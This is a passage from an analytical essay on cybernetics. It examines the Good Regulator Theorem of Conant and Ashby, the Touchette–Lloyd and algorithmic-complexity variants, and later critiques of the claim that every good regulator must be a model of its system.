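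But "modelling" is too strong a word for what the inequality guarantees. In Touchette and Lloyd's example with the perfect sensor, the sensor is a single logic gate that copies the bit, and a second gate does the flipping. The responses have the maximum possible mutual information with the bit. The device briefly stores a copy of the bit, which makes it a model in the sense of stored information, but it predicts nothing and contains no information about what would happen if it flipped a 0.

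The two ways of using the thermometer also have the same mutual information, because halving a correction loses none of the information in the reading. Yet the halved correction removes half a bit of entropy, while the full correction removes none. I(S; R) does not measure how well the correction suits the room and the thermometer. If anything in the example counts as knowledge of the system, it is the choice of what fraction of the reading to correct by.

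Conversely, a regulator can have an excellent model and no mutual information. An engineer might study a machine, work out what every control does and conclude that the reset button is always the best choice. She would then press it every time, so I(S; R) would be zero. The theorem gives no information about her either, because the reset button makes ΔH_open so large that no result could show that she had observed the machine's state.

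The inequality establishes that the response depends on the state, and it measures this dependence in bits. A regulator that predicts the state and acts on the prediction has such a dependence, but so does a wire that carries a signal from the state to the response without predicting anything.

### The algorithmic regulator

Mutual information also requires probabilities. One can estimate them for a thermostat by testing it on a thousand mornings, but a central bank goes through each crisis only once. A single state and a single response have no entropy unless someone specifies what else might have happened.

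Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, replaces entropy with Kolmogorov complexity, which applies to a single record. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million 0s has a very low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost always has a complexity of about a million, since usually no program is much shorter than one that lists every toss. Changing the programming language changes K by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the string.

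The world and the regulator are both programs in this setting, W and Q (Ruffini's letter for the regulator is R). They exchange signals for a fixed number of steps and the world produces a string of bits, z₁. Ruffini then supposes that the same world runs with a silent regulator, which sends 0 at every step, and produces z₀. The gap between the two complexities measures success:

Δ = K(z₀) − K(z₁).

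Q is a good algorithmic regulator of W if Δ is positive. This agrees with the idea that regulation keeps things steady, because a steady record is easy to compress.

Shared information has a counterpart too:

M(W : Q) = K(W) + K(Q) − K(W, Q).

M(W : Q) is the number of bits saved by describing the world's program and the regulator's program together instead of separately. Ruffini says that the regulator contains a model of the world when M(W : Q) is positive, beyond a small margin of error, which means that knowing the regulator's program makes the world's program shorter to describe. This is a loose standard, since two programs that happened to use the same long multiplication table would meet it even if the table had nothing to do with regulation.

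The theorem makes the following assumptions:

- Both programs are deterministic, and nothing outside them affects the run.
- Each program is the shortest one that does its job.
- Before seeing any output, an observer gives every program of n bits a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, so that each extra bit halves it. The programs are written so that none is the beginning of another, which keeps the total from exceeding 1.

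Given the regulated output z₁ and the complexity of z₀, the posterior probability of any particular pair of programs then satisfies

P(W, Q | z₁, K(z₀)) ≤ C · 2^(M(W : Q) − Δ),

where C is a constant that depends on the programming language and not on W, Q or their output.

The proof starts from the fact that a pair's posterior probability is at most a constant times 2^(K(z₁) − K(W, Q)), so long explanations of a simple output are improbable. By the definition of shared information, K(W, Q) equals K(W) + K(Q) − M(W : Q). The world's program can print z₀ with no input from the regulator, so K(W) is at least K(z₀), less a constant. Substituting this bounds the exponent above by M(W : Q) − Δ − K(Q), plus a constant. Ruffini then drops K(Q), which is never negative, to get the stated bound.

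For example, if the output takes 1,000 bits to describe under a silent regulator and 50 bits under the real one, Δ is 950. A pair of programs that share no information then has a posterior probability of at most C · 2⁻⁹⁵⁰, and each bit they share doubles that bound. Ruffini concludes that a large Δ makes it exponentially unlikely that the regulator and the world share little information.

Restoring the term that Ruffini drops, K(Q), weakens this conclusion considerably. A regulator cannot share more information than its own program contains, so M(W : Q) never exceeds K(Q) by more than a constant. The ceiling for every pair is therefore about C · 2^(−Δ), however much the two programs share. Shared information can only offset the length of the regulator's own program, so it makes almost no difference when that program is very short.

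Ruffini also states a bound on groups of pairs: those with M(W : Q) ≤ Δ − k have a combined probability of at most a constant times 2⁻ᵏ. This doesn't follow from a bound on single pairs, because a group may contain a vast number of pairs, and an off switch is a counterexample to the group bound. For any incompressible string of 1,000 bits, there is a world that prints the string if the regulator is silent, but prints 1,000 zeros if the regulator's first signal is a 1. A regulator that always sends 1 achieves a gap of nearly 1,000 bits, but its program is tiny, so it shares almost no information with the world.

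One such world exists for every incompressible string. Describing the world and its switch takes only slightly more bits than describing the string, and any other pair with the same silent output must also contain a description of that string. The coding results that Ruffini uses therefore imply that the pairs with a switch keep at least a fixed share of the posterior probability, no matter how large the gap is.

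Ruffini acknowledges in an appendix that a single run can look simple even though the two programs share almost nothing. For example, if a world multiplies its output by the regulator's signal, a signal of 0 blanks the output. He argues that such runs are rare if, in a given world, every sequence of signals from the regulator leads to a different output. That condition is another form of Ashby's ban on repeats, and a switch violates it. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem handles the switch correctly because always sending 1 is a blind response and so counts towards ΔH_open, whereas Ruffini's baseline covers only a silent regulator.

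Even for a single case, the framework defines what it means for a regulator to have made a record more orderly, or for two programs to share information, without specifying how often each kind of world occurs. But it still relies on probability. A preference for short programs replaces the missing frequencies, and the theorem's conclusion is about what an observer with that preference should believe.

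It is also difficult to apply, because no algorithm can compute K for every string. Ruffini suggests using an ordinary file compressor to estimate the complexity of the output with the regulator on and off. A compressor gives only an upper limit on each complexity, so the estimated difference may be too large or too small. For example, if the unregulated world prints the digits of π, a standard compressor will find almost no pattern in them, although a short program can generate them, and the estimated difference will be far too large.

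He also recommends running trivial regulators for comparison, including one that sends random signals. Adding regulators that send the same signal at every step would detect the off switch, since one that always sends 1 would do as well as the regulator under test.

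## What Conant and Ashby proved in 1970

Ashby's law and the Touchette–Lloyd bound limit how well any regulator can do. In 1970 Conant and Ashby asked what the best regulator for a given system must be like. They proved that it never needs to act at random, so its policy can assign a single response to each system state. They called such a regulator a model of the system, but the proof does not depend on the name.

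### The setup and the theorem

Conant and Ashby take as given the possible states and responses, the probability p(s) of each state, and the mapping ψ from each state-response pair to an outcome. The designer can choose any policy p(R | S) but nothing else, and the regulator observes the whole state.

The probability of an outcome z is then

p(z) = Σ p(s) p(r | s),

where the sum runs over every combination of s and r for which ψ(s, r) = z. A regulator is optimal if no other policy gives a smaller H(Z).

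Conant and Ashby proved that the "simplest optimal regulator" of a system produces events R that are a function of the system's events S. If h is that function, then R = h(S), and the conditional entropy H(R | S) is zero.

The proof first shows that under an optimal regulator, each state of the system always leads to the same outcome. It then shows that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to each state.

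### Why an optimal regulator never mixes outcomes

The first step is a lemma: under an optimal policy, all the responses that the regulator might give to a particular state lead to the same outcome. (The state must have a positive probability, since what a regulator would do in a state that never occurs has no effect on H(Z).)

To prove it, suppose that an optimal regulator breaks this rule. In some state s, it sometimes gives response r₁, which leads to outcome z₁, and sometimes r₂, which leads to a different outcome, z₂. Let p(z₁) and p(z₂) be the total probabilities of these outcomes across all states, with the outcomes labelled so that p(z₁) is at least as large as p(z₂).

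Now change the policy in state s only, giving r₁ slightly more often and r₂ slightly less often. This raises p(z₁) by some small amount δ and lowers p(z₂) by the same amount. No other outcome becomes more or less likely. Differentiating the entropy formula gives the rate at which H(Z) changes:

dH/dδ = log₂ [(p(z₂) − δ) / (p(z₁) + δ)].

For any positive δ, the fraction is less than one, so its logarithm is negative and the new policy has a lower H(Z) than the original. This contradicts the assumption that the original policy was optimal.

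The slope stays negative as δ grows, so the entropy keeps falling until the regulator no longer uses r₂ in state s. The argument also shows how to improve any policy that mixes outcomes. For each mixture, the regulator should drop the response whose outcome is less likely overall, or either response if the outcomes are equally likely.

Conant and Ashby relied on a known property of entropy instead of deriving the slope. Making two probabilities more unequal, while keeping their sum the same, lowers the entropy. Cardinal, Fiorini and Joret (2010) state a more general version in *Minimum Entropy Combinatorial Optimization Problems*. If outcomes are listed in their original order from most to least likely, a change that does not reduce the probability of the first outcome, or the combined probability of the first two, the first three and so on, cannot raise the entropy. It lowers the entropy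 unless every probability stays the same.

In the law of requisite variety, random responses already raise the lower bound on outcome entropy through the term H(R | D). But the lemma holds for every table, including tables with repeats, which the simple form of that law excludes.

The lemma requires the probabilities of the states to stay the same whatever the regulator does. Conant and Ashby call the system the regulator's "opponent", but it never adapts to the regulator's choices. In rock-paper-scissors, a player benefits from choosing at random because the other player could exploit a predictable pattern. The system can't do this, so the regulator gains nothing by being unpredictable.

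### What "simplest" adds

The lemma still allows randomness that makes no difference to the outcome. If r₁ and r₂ both lead from state s to the same outcome, the regulator can respond to s with r₁ every time, with r₂ every time, or by choosing between them at random. All three policies produce the same p(Z), so if one of them is optimal, they all are.

To remove this remaining randomness, Conant and Ashby pick any one of the responses that the regulator uses in a given state, then set its probability to one and the others' to zero. The state still leads to the same outcome, so H(Z) does not change. Doing this for every state produces an optimal policy whose probabilities are all zero or one. This policy is the mapping h, which completes the proof.

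Conant and Ashby call optimal regulators that keep the extra randomness "unnecessarily complex". Complexity here refers only to this randomness, not to how many parts a regulator has, how much it remembers or how long its program is. Suppose a machine has a hundred reset buttons that all do the same thing. One regulator always presses the first button, and another follows a list that assigns a different button to each of a hundred states. Both are deterministic and optimal, so they count as equally simple. A regulator that tosses a coin to choose between the first two buttons counts as more complex than either.

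The theorem does not work in reverse, since a regulator can follow a mapping and still regulate very badly. In Ashby's three-by-three table, only three of the 27 mappings from rows to columns hold the outcome constant. A regulator that always chooses the first column also follows a mapping, but it removes no variation.

### Harwood's three-state example

In *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Alfred Harwood (2024) illustrates both steps with a system that has three equally likely states. In state s₁, response r₁ leads to outcome z₁ and r₂ leads to z₃. In state s₂, r₂ and r₃ both lead to z₁. State s₃ also has a response that leads to z₁.

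His first regulator obtains z₁ in states s₂ and s₃ but tosses a fair coin between r₁ and r₂ in state s₁. The outcome is therefore z₁ with a probability of 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 5/6, and z₃ with a probability of 1/6. The entropy is

(5/6) log₂ (6/5) + (1/6) log₂ 6 ≈ 0.65 bits.

By the lemma, this cannot be the minimum, because the two responses to s₁ lead to different outcomes. Since z₁ is the more likely outcome overall, the regulator should give r₁ more often. Varying the coin's bias shows the effect:

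| Probability of r₁ in state s₁ | p(z₁) | p(z₃) | H(Z) in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.918 |
| 0.5 | 0.833 | 0.167 | 0.650 |
| 0.75 | 0.917 | 0.083 | 0.414 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The policy in the first row is also deterministic, but it is the worst of the four. Removing randomness helps only if the regulator settles on the right response. Settling on r₂ would raise the entropy from 0.65 to 0.918 bits.

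Harwood's other random regulator chooses at random between r₂ and r₃ in state s₂, but it always obtains z₁. The outcome's entropy is zero, so the regulator is optimal, but the randomness serves no purpose. Always giving r₂ in that state, or always giving r₃, would produce a simplest optimal regulator, so the theorem does not establish a unique best mapping.

### Ties between outcome distributions

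To keep the proof short, Conant and Ashby assume that all optimal policies share a single p(Z). Without this assumption, different policies might achieve the same minimal entropy with different probabilities for the outcomes. Conant and Ashby say that allowing for such ties would complicate the proof without changing anything essential.

Taken literally, the assumption excludes Ashby's three-by-three table, because holding the outcome at *a*, *b* or *c* gives three different distributions, each with zero entropy.

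Harwood (2025) correctly argues in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* that the assumption is unnecessary. The proof of the lemma compares a single optimal policy only with a slightly altered version of itself, so it doesn't matter whether all optimal policies share a distribution. The second step only replaces some responses with others that lead to the same outcome, so the chosen policy's distribution doesn't change.

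Harwood also gives a different proof, which deals with ties directly. Hold the policy fixed everywhere except in one state, where the regulator gives r₁ with probability q and r₂ with probability 1 − q. Let p₁ be the distribution of outcomes that would result if it always gave r₁ in that state, and p₂ the distribution if it always gave r₂. The actual distribution is a mixture of the two, and because entropy is concave,

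H(q p₁ + (1 − q) p₂) ≥ q H(p₁) + (1 − q) H(p₂).

If q lies strictly between 0 and 1, the two sides are equal only when p₁ and p₂ are identical. When one of the distributions has lower entropy, the regulator does best by always giving the response that produces it. When the distributions differ but have the same entropy, the regulator can always give either response, and any mixture is worse than both. When they are identical, q has no effect on the outcomes, and the simplicity requirement rules out the mixture.

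This proof also covers systems in which chance affects the outcome even after the state and response are known, because the inequality holds for any p₁ and p₂. Conant and Ashby's lemma requires ψ to give one definite outcome. Harwood also uses the inequality for regulators that see only part of the state. Wentworth had already treated that case for a different measure of success.

### How the best mapping depends on the probabilities

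Harwood notes in his explanation of the 1970 proof that it does not depend on the distribution over S. Changing that distribution, he writes, "will not change the properties of a good regulator". This is true of the property the theorem establishes, since some deterministic policy is optimal whatever the probabilities. But which policy is optimal can change with the distribution.

Suppose there are three states and two responses, with these outcomes:

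| | r₁ | r₂ |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ | a | b |
| s₂ | a | a |
| s₃ | b | b |

The regulator has a real choice only in state s₁, because s₂ always leads to *a* and s₃ always leads to *b*. Let the three states have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. If the regulator chooses *a* in state s₁, the outcomes have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the entropy is 0.88 bits. If it chooses *b*, they have probabilities of 0.5 each, and the entropy is 1 bit. The best choice is therefore *a*. Swapping the probabilities of s₂ and s₃ reverses the answer:

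| p(s₁), p(s₂), p(s₃) | H(Z) with *a* in s₁ | H(Z) with *b* in s₁ | Best choice in s₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.88 | 1 | *a* |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.97 | 0.97 | either |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1 | 0.88 | *b* |

State s₁ is equally likely in all three rows and offers the same two outcomes, so the best response to it changes only because the probabilities of the other states change. The regulator should add the probability of s₁ to whichever outcome is already more likely. In the middle row, the two responses give different distributions with the same entropy. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them in state s₁ would give an entropy of 1 bit, which is worse than always choosing the same one.

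Harwood's three-state example cannot show this dependence because its best regulator holds the outcome constant. A constant outcome has zero entropy however likely each state is, so the mapping that produces it is optimal for every p(S). The probabilities matter only when no policy can eliminate all variation in the outcome.

Conant and Ashby were aware of the dependence. They write that if the statistics of the system change slowly, the theorem applies to any period in which p(S) is roughly constant, and that over longer periods "the mapping h will change appropriately". The mapping can change suddenly even when the probabilities change gradually. As p(s₂) drifts from just above 0.4 to just below it, and p(s₃) rises by the same amount, the best response to s₁ switches from r₁ to r₂. A designer therefore needs to know how common the states are, as well as what each response does.

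This dependence comes from using entropy to measure success. If *a* is in the goal set and *b* is not, a regulator that aims for the goal set should choose *a* in state s₁ whatever it does in other states. Similarly, a regulator that minimises the root-mean-square value of numerical outcomes can pick the smallest available magnitude in each state. With criteria like these, the regulator can choose the best response to each state separately, so it clearly doesn't need to randomise. Conant and Ashby needed a more involved proof because, with entropy, a choice that looks good in one state may spread out the outcomes as a whole.

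Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, judged regulators by expected utility, the average value of the outcomes they produce. In a remark that Harwood quotes, he observed that under an entropy criterion the choice for one input can affect the best choice for others, and he was unsure whether his own result would still hold. This interdependence does not invalidate the 1970 theorem, because the proof changes the response to one state at a time while holding the others fixed. Whatever those other responses are, mixing two outcomes in the remaining state is never optimal.

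### Searching among the mappings

Conant and Ashby concluded from the theorem that anyone looking for the best regulator need only search among the mappings from S to R. This rules out infinitely many random policies, but 20 states and three responses still leave 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, mappings to search.

Improving one response at a time does not always lead to the best mapping. Suppose four states are equally likely. In s₁ and s₂ the regulator can obtain outcome *a* or *c*, and in s₃ and s₄ it can obtain *b* or *c*. Choosing *a* in the first two states and *b* in the other two gives an outcome entropy of 1 bit. Switching to *c* in any single state raises the entropy to 1.5 bits, so a designer who tests one change at a time will conclude that the mapping is already optimal. But switching to *c* in all four states reduces the entropy to zero.

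Computer scientists have studied the same problem under the name minimum entropy set cover. Given a collection of elements and a number of overlapping sets, one assigns each element to a set that contains it, trying to minimize the entropy of the sets' shares of the elements. For a regulator, the elements are the system states, and each outcome has a set containing the states in which some response can produce it. By the lemma, the regulator has to assign each state to one outcome, so the two problems are identical when all the states are equally likely. Cardinal and colleagues had other applications in mind, such as working out from genetic data which variants a person inherited together.

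They analyse a "greedy" method, which first finds the outcome that the regulator can obtain in the most states and assigns all those states to it. It repeats this with the remaining states until none are left. In the four-state example, it chooses *c* first and reaches the optimum.

The method can also go wrong. Suppose six states are equally likely. Outcome *a* is available in states 1, 2 and 3, outcome *b* in states 4, 5 and 6, and outcome *c* in states 1, 2, 4 and 5. The greedy method begins with *c* because it covers four states, and then needs *a* for state 3 and *b* for state 6. The entropy is 1.25 bits. Using *a* and *b* for three states each would have given 1 bit.

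Cardinal and colleagues proved that the greedy method always comes within log₂ e, or about 1.44 bits, of the minimum. This guarantee is useful when there are hundreds of possible outcomes but not when there are only two, because the entropy of two outcomes cannot exceed 1 bit. They also proved that guaranteeing any smaller error is NP-hard, so a fast method for doing so would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe have none. Finding an exactly optimal regulator must therefore be NP-hard too, even when the designer knows the whole table and the probability of every state.

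## Does the theorem show that a regulator is a model?

Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator gives one fixed response to each system state. Their title makes a larger claim about every good regulator. In the abstract, they write that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be "isomorphic" with the system it regulates, and that making a model is therefore necessary. In their discussion, they claim that the theorem changes model-making "from optional to compulsory" and founds a "theoretical neurology". They conclude that the brain must model its environment.

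Researchers have relied on these larger claims. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* lists works in neuroscience and psychology that cite the theorem, the internal model principle or both. It also mentions an advice paper for new robotics students that cites the two results as showing that learning an optimal policy entails learning a model. The article found only limited discussion of the theorem itself, none of it detailed. A comment on *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* raises the worry that many of these researchers may have trusted the theorem's title without checking the proof.

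Most of the criticism has appeared on blogs and forums. In 2016 the mathematician John Baez wrote that he got stuck on the paper, which uses basic notation in unusual ways and does not clearly state its hypotheses and conclusion. He offered his own guess at the core of the theorem. Wentworth was harsher in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, calling the original paper's title and summary perhaps "the most misleading" he had seen on a mathematics paper. In *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, a graduate student at the University of Illinois reports explaining the idea to a teacher there, who thought it trivial.

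The proof is correct, and its conclusion is indeed modest. The dispute is about the step from that conclusion to the title.

### "Every good regulator"

The proof covers only optimal regulators. It doesn't apply to a regulator that misses the minimum entropy by even a thousandth of a bit, and real animals and machines probably miss it by more.

The theorem doesn't cover all optimal regulators either. Conant and Ashby admit that some are not models, but call these "unnecessarily complex". Suppose a waterworks must hold the pressure steady and has two identical pumps, which an engineer alternates by date so that they wear evenly. The pressure is as steady as it would be with one pump, so the regulator is optimal. But the choice of pump depends on the date and not on the state of the water system, so by their definition the regulator is not a model. The alternation is unnecessary only if steady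 pressure is the sole goal, and here the engineer also wants the pumps to wear evenly.

One defence of the title is that a designer can consider only mappings from states to responses without excluding the best achievable result. For design, this is nearly as useful as a theorem about every regulator.

A neuroscientist is in a different position, because the brain already exists. Proving that some optimal regulator follows a mapping does not show that the brain does. The abstract limits the claim to a brain that is "successful and efficient". Efficiency usually means saving energy or tissue, but the proof is only about avoiding responses that vary while the state stays the same. The paper gives no reason to think that evolution removes such variation.

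The word "good" is also a problem, because outcomes can have low entropy without being desirable. Harwood cites an example from Daniel Scholten, who wrote a primer on the theorem. A thermostat that almost always holds a room at 350°F (about 177°C) produces outcomes with very low entropy, but the room is far too hot for people.

Minimizing entropy can even require a regulator to fail at its task. Suppose a cook receives orders for fish, meat and soup equally often. Serving each customer the right dish gives three equally likely outcomes and an entropy of 1.585 bits. Burning every meal gives a single outcome, "burnt", with an entropy of zero, so it is optimal by this criterion.

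One can fix this by judging regulators by whether outcomes fall within a goal set, or by expected utility. The mapping still follows, since randomness doesn't help under these criteria either. But by the same reasoning, randomness doesn't help a regulator that seeks the worst possible outcomes, so the mapping has little to do with good regulation.

### Constant and identity regulators

A regulator that is both optimal and as simple as the theorem requires is a "model" in the sense that R = h(S) for some mapping h. This mapping can be very uninformative.

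A museum wants to keep the light on a manuscript constant. The system state is the weather, and the response is the position of a shutter:

| | Open | Half-open | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcast | medium | low | dark |
| Bright | high | medium | dark |
| Dazzling | very high | high | dark |

Darkness is the only outcome available in all three kinds of weather, so the one optimal regulator always keeps the shutter closed. It maps every kind of weather to "closed". By the paper's definition, a shutter nailed shut is therefore a model of the weather. It is also a model of the stock market, since its position is a constant function of share prices too. Harwood doesn't think it sensible to call such a regulator a model.

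The best reply is that all models leave things out. A subway map omits nearly everything about a city, and a homomorphism may merge distinct states. A regulator needs only the distinctions that affect its task, and the weather makes no difference when the shutter is closed. This is a reasonable account of what a model may omit, but a subway map that showed all the stations as a single dot would be useless. If a constant response counts as a model, then every deterministic regulator counts as one, however badly it regulates.

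At the other extreme, h may be the identity mapping. Suppose someone places a weight of 1 to 10 kilograms on the left pan of a balance, and the regulator must keep the balance level by loading the right pan. The best response is always an equal weight, so h maps each weight to itself. Wentworth objects that a regulator that only returned its input would still count as a model, even if the system were very complex.

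A perfect copy is arguably a model if anything is, since Conant and Ashby's first example was a replica of a cathedral. This is right if "model" means stored information. If the ten weights are equally likely, the response carries all 3.32 bits about the state, whereas the shutter carries none about the weather. But a wire could pass the number from one side to the other without containing any information about how a balance tips or which weight comes next.

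"Isomorphic" is also the wrong word for this relation in general, because an isomorphism works in both directions. The weather determines the position of the shutter, but nobody can work out the weather from a shutter that is always closed. In general, one can claim at most a homomorphism. Conant and Ashby warned that one could make almost any such title true by adjusting the definitions. Their warning applies to their own title, because they chose a definition so weak that a nailed shutter meets it.

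### A regulator that already sees the state

The identity regulator's task is so easy because the proof gives it the system state, S, as an input, leaving it nothing to infer. Wentworth points out that the paper describes a problem in which the regulator may observe something other than S, but then solves one in which it observes S, without mentioning the difference.

Conant and Ashby's remarks on their first diagram contain a better answer. There, the disturbance affects the system and the regulator separately, so the regulator sees the disturbance d, not the state φ(d) that it produces. Conant and Ashby note that "the modelling is stronger" in this arrangement. The theorem now gives

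ρ(d) = h(φ(d)), for every disturbance d.

If two disturbances put the system in the same state, the regulator must respond to both in the same way, even though it observes only the disturbances. Suppose either snow or a stranded aircraft can close an airport's north runway, and the control tower is told only "snow" or "stranded aircraft". Under the theorem, the tower gives the same instruction in both cases, as if it had first worked out that the runway was closed.

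This restriction can exclude most mappings from disturbances to responses. If four disturbances lead in pairs to two states and the regulator has three possible responses, there are 3⁴ = 81 mappings, but only 3² = 9 of them always give the same response to the same state. Wentworth proposes a similar reading, in which the regulator receives data that determine the state, and he thinks Conant and Ashby probably intended something like it.

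However, good regulation does not always require this restriction. Suppose the tower can redirect arrivals to the east or the west runway with equal success. It could send them east after snow and west after a breakdown. This policy is deterministic and its outcome is just as good, but the response is no longer a function of the system state.

Conant and Ashby exclude the policy because they measure simplicity relative to the state. Someone who knows only that the north runway is closed cannot tell which instruction the tower will give, so H(R | S) is positive and the regulator counts as unnecessarily complex. Optimality alone would exclude such a policy if, in each state, only one response led to the outcome that the regulator obtains there. Otherwise the exclusion depends on the simplicity requirement, which has to rule out a regulator that merely treats snow and breakdowns differently.

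### Behaviour and mechanism

Even this stronger reading describes only what the regulator does. One control tower might keep a plan of the airport, mark the north runway as closed and then choose an instruction. Another might have a card that reads "snow: send arrivals east; stranded aircraft: send arrivals east". Both towers have the same policy and produce the same outcomes. The theorem's premises concern only a regulator's policy and outcomes, so its conclusion applies equally to both. As Wentworth puts it, a regulator of the required kind is equivalent to one that reconstructs the system's state and then acts on it, but it need not perform the reconstruction.

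One could defend the title by saying that a regulator must *be* a model but need not contain one. Conant and Ashby explain that its actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping". On this reading, the tower with the card is a model because its behaviour mirrors the state of the runways, however it works inside. This is the weakest reading of the title and the one the proof best supports.

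The theorem does not support Conant and Ashby's claims about the brain. They hoped that a proof would predict "modes of brain operation that the experimenter could seek", and they concluded that learning must proceed by forming models. But the theorem does not deal with learning. It predicts that the same state will always receive the same response, which an experimenter could check by watching the animal's behaviour. The theorem does not support the robotics advice either, since a policy can be optimal however the robot acquired it.

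Conant and Ashby also compare the brain to the heart. Engineers who understand pumps know what a heart ought to do and can measure how efficiently it does it, and they wanted a similar standard for the brain. The comparison suits the law of requisite variety better than the theorem, because the law gives the least outcome entropy that a brain with a given amount of information could achieve. This is a standard of performance that doesn't specify how the brain must work.

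Inquiry Into Inquiry's *Homunculomorphisms • 2* (2016), a reply to Baez, usefully separates the question of whether a regulator has "knowledge" of the system from the question of whether that knowledge is a model. The theorem settles neither question. The closed shutter has no knowledge of the weather. The tower's card might record what an expert learned over many years without containing a plan of the runways.

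The theorem does not show that a regulator must predict. Conant and Ashby note that their variables may depend on earlier events, so the scheme can cover regulators with memory if one defines the sets suitably. For example, S could be the positions of all aircraft throughout a day and R all the tower's instructions that day. But the proof allows any policy p(R | S), including one in which the instruction at 9 a.m. depends on where an aircraft will be at 5 p.m. A regulator that receives the whole day as its input doesn't need to forecast.

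The original proof does not work as written if policies can use only past events, because it relies on changing the response to one state while leaving the others alone. When two days begin in the same way, the tower cannot change its morning instruction for one without changing it for the other. A theorem about prediction therefore needs a different argument.

### When the mapping is one-to-one

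The abstract's claim that the regulator must be isomorphic with the system is correct under two extra conditions. In the table, different system states must lead to different outcomes under any fixed response. Regulation must also be perfect, meaning the outcome is always the same value, z.

Suppose two different states, s₁ and s₂, received the same response, r. Perfect regulation would require

ψ(s₁, r) = z and ψ(s₂, r) = z.

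If two states shared the response r, the column for r would contain z twice, which contradicts the first condition. So h is one-to-one, and anyone who sees the response can work out the state. The balance meets both conditions. For a fixed weight on the right, different weights on the left produce different tilts, and if the balance is always level, anyone who sees the right pan can work out what is on the left.

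This argument doesn't need the simplicity requirement. A perfect regulator may choose randomly among several responses to one state, but it can't use any of them in another state, so the response always identifies the state. In systems of this kind, every perfect regulator therefore carries complete information about the system state. This result is closer to the title's claim about "every" good regulator than anything the 1970 proof provides.

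The conclusion also weakens gradually as regulation gets worse. In a table without repeats, once the response is known, the state and the outcome are equally uncertain, because each determines the other. Therefore

H(S | R) = H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z).

A regulator that leaves one bit of entropy in the outcome lacks at most one bit of information about the state. Ashby's six-mark dial illustrates this if the pointer's six initial positions are equally likely and the regulator uses its responses as well as possible:

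| Available responses | H(Z) | H(S given R) | States sharing each response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn back 0 to 5 marks | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Turn back 0, 1 or 2 marks | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Leave the pointer alone | 2.585 | 2.585 | 6 |

The inequality is the law of requisite variety with the system state in place of the disturbance. The partial rescue therefore depends on Ashby's 1956 law, not on the 1970 proof. It also shows that the state is a function of the response, whereas the 1970 theorem shows the reverse.

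Few systems meet both conditions, because the regulator would need at least as many responses as there are states. Twenty aircraft that can each be in one of ten positions have 10²⁰ possible arrangements, and a control tower would need a separate instruction for each to meet both conditions. In practice, one instruction has to cover many arrangements, which is possible only if the table has repeats or some variation in the outcome is acceptable.

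The system must also have no irrelevant details. If the description of the state includes the colour of each aircraft, two states that differ only in colour lead to the same outcome, and the table has repeats. Leaving colour out of the description removes them. The museum's description can't leave out the weather in the same way, because the weather matters when the shutter is open, though not when it is closed. Reset buttons, off switches and thick walls all make different states equivalent, and a single response that does so is enough to break the first condition.

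Even when the theorem's conditions hold, the mapping only pairs states with responses. Unlike the machine homomorphism of Hartmanis and Stearns, it doesn't preserve how one state leads to the next, so the wire that copies a weight from one pan to the other still counts as a model.

### Recent work that builds on the theorem

The paper still has sympathetic readers. Crutchfield relates it to later advances in nonlinear dynamics and information theory. Alicea, Hough and colleagues want to use the theorem to help design AI systems that learn a compressed representation of the world (*A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, 2025).

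They take the theorem to mean that every good regulator must contain a good approximation of the system, and they treat the relation between the two as one-to-one. The proof does not justify the step from being a model to containing one. The relation is one-to-one under the conditions for the partial rescue, but not in general. A one-to-one mapping is also hard to reconcile with the aim of compression, because it merges no states. In one of their own illustrations, a regulator with three states handles a system with six, so some of the system's states must share a regulator state.

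Alicea and colleagues suggest Daisyworld as a candidate good regulator that provides a world model. Daisyworld is James Lovelock's simulation of a planet where dark and light daisies grow. Dark daisies absorb sunlight and warm the planet, while light ones reflect sunlight and cool it. As the sun grows brighter, the balance between the two shifts, which keeps the temperature within a range where daisies can live. The simulation is a good example of regulation by feedback and remains stable under many disturbances.

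However, the 1970 theorem doesn't apply directly to Daisyworld, so a claim that Daisyworld contains a model of its sun needs a different argument. The daisies and the temperature affect each other, but the proof requires that the regulator's actions not affect the probabilities of the system's states. The theorem also covers only optimal regulators, and Alicea and colleagues describe Daisyworld's stable state as an equilibrium rather than a global optimum.

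Many systems in artificial life, the study of lifelike behaviour in simulations and machines, perform tasks with no apparent model. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) take this as a sign that Conant and Ashby's theorem doesn't easily extend beyond its restricted setting. They keep the intuition that a good regulator involves a model, but look for that model in an observer's interpretation of the regulator.

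## Thermostats, feedback and the internal model principle

A room thermostat senses only the temperature of the room and keeps it close to whatever value its owner sets, so it seems to model nothing. A reader commenting on *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* used this example to object to the whole 1970 approach, arguing that the theorem doesn't apply to thermostats or to anything else in control theory.

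The same reader objected that the 1970 setup does not include time, that its regulator never senses the outcome, and that the outcome never affects the system state. A thermostat's heater, by contrast, warms the air that its sensor will measure a minute later. Harwood replied that the setup is a toy model. He said it could be imagined as repeating at every time step without memory, and that a regulator with enough information about the system would not need to sense the outcome. For systems that run continuously in time, he pointed to the internal model principle.

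*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* gives a thermostat as the typical example of the theorem, but that thermostat measures fluctuations in the outside temperature, which most thermostats do not do.

### Error control and cause control

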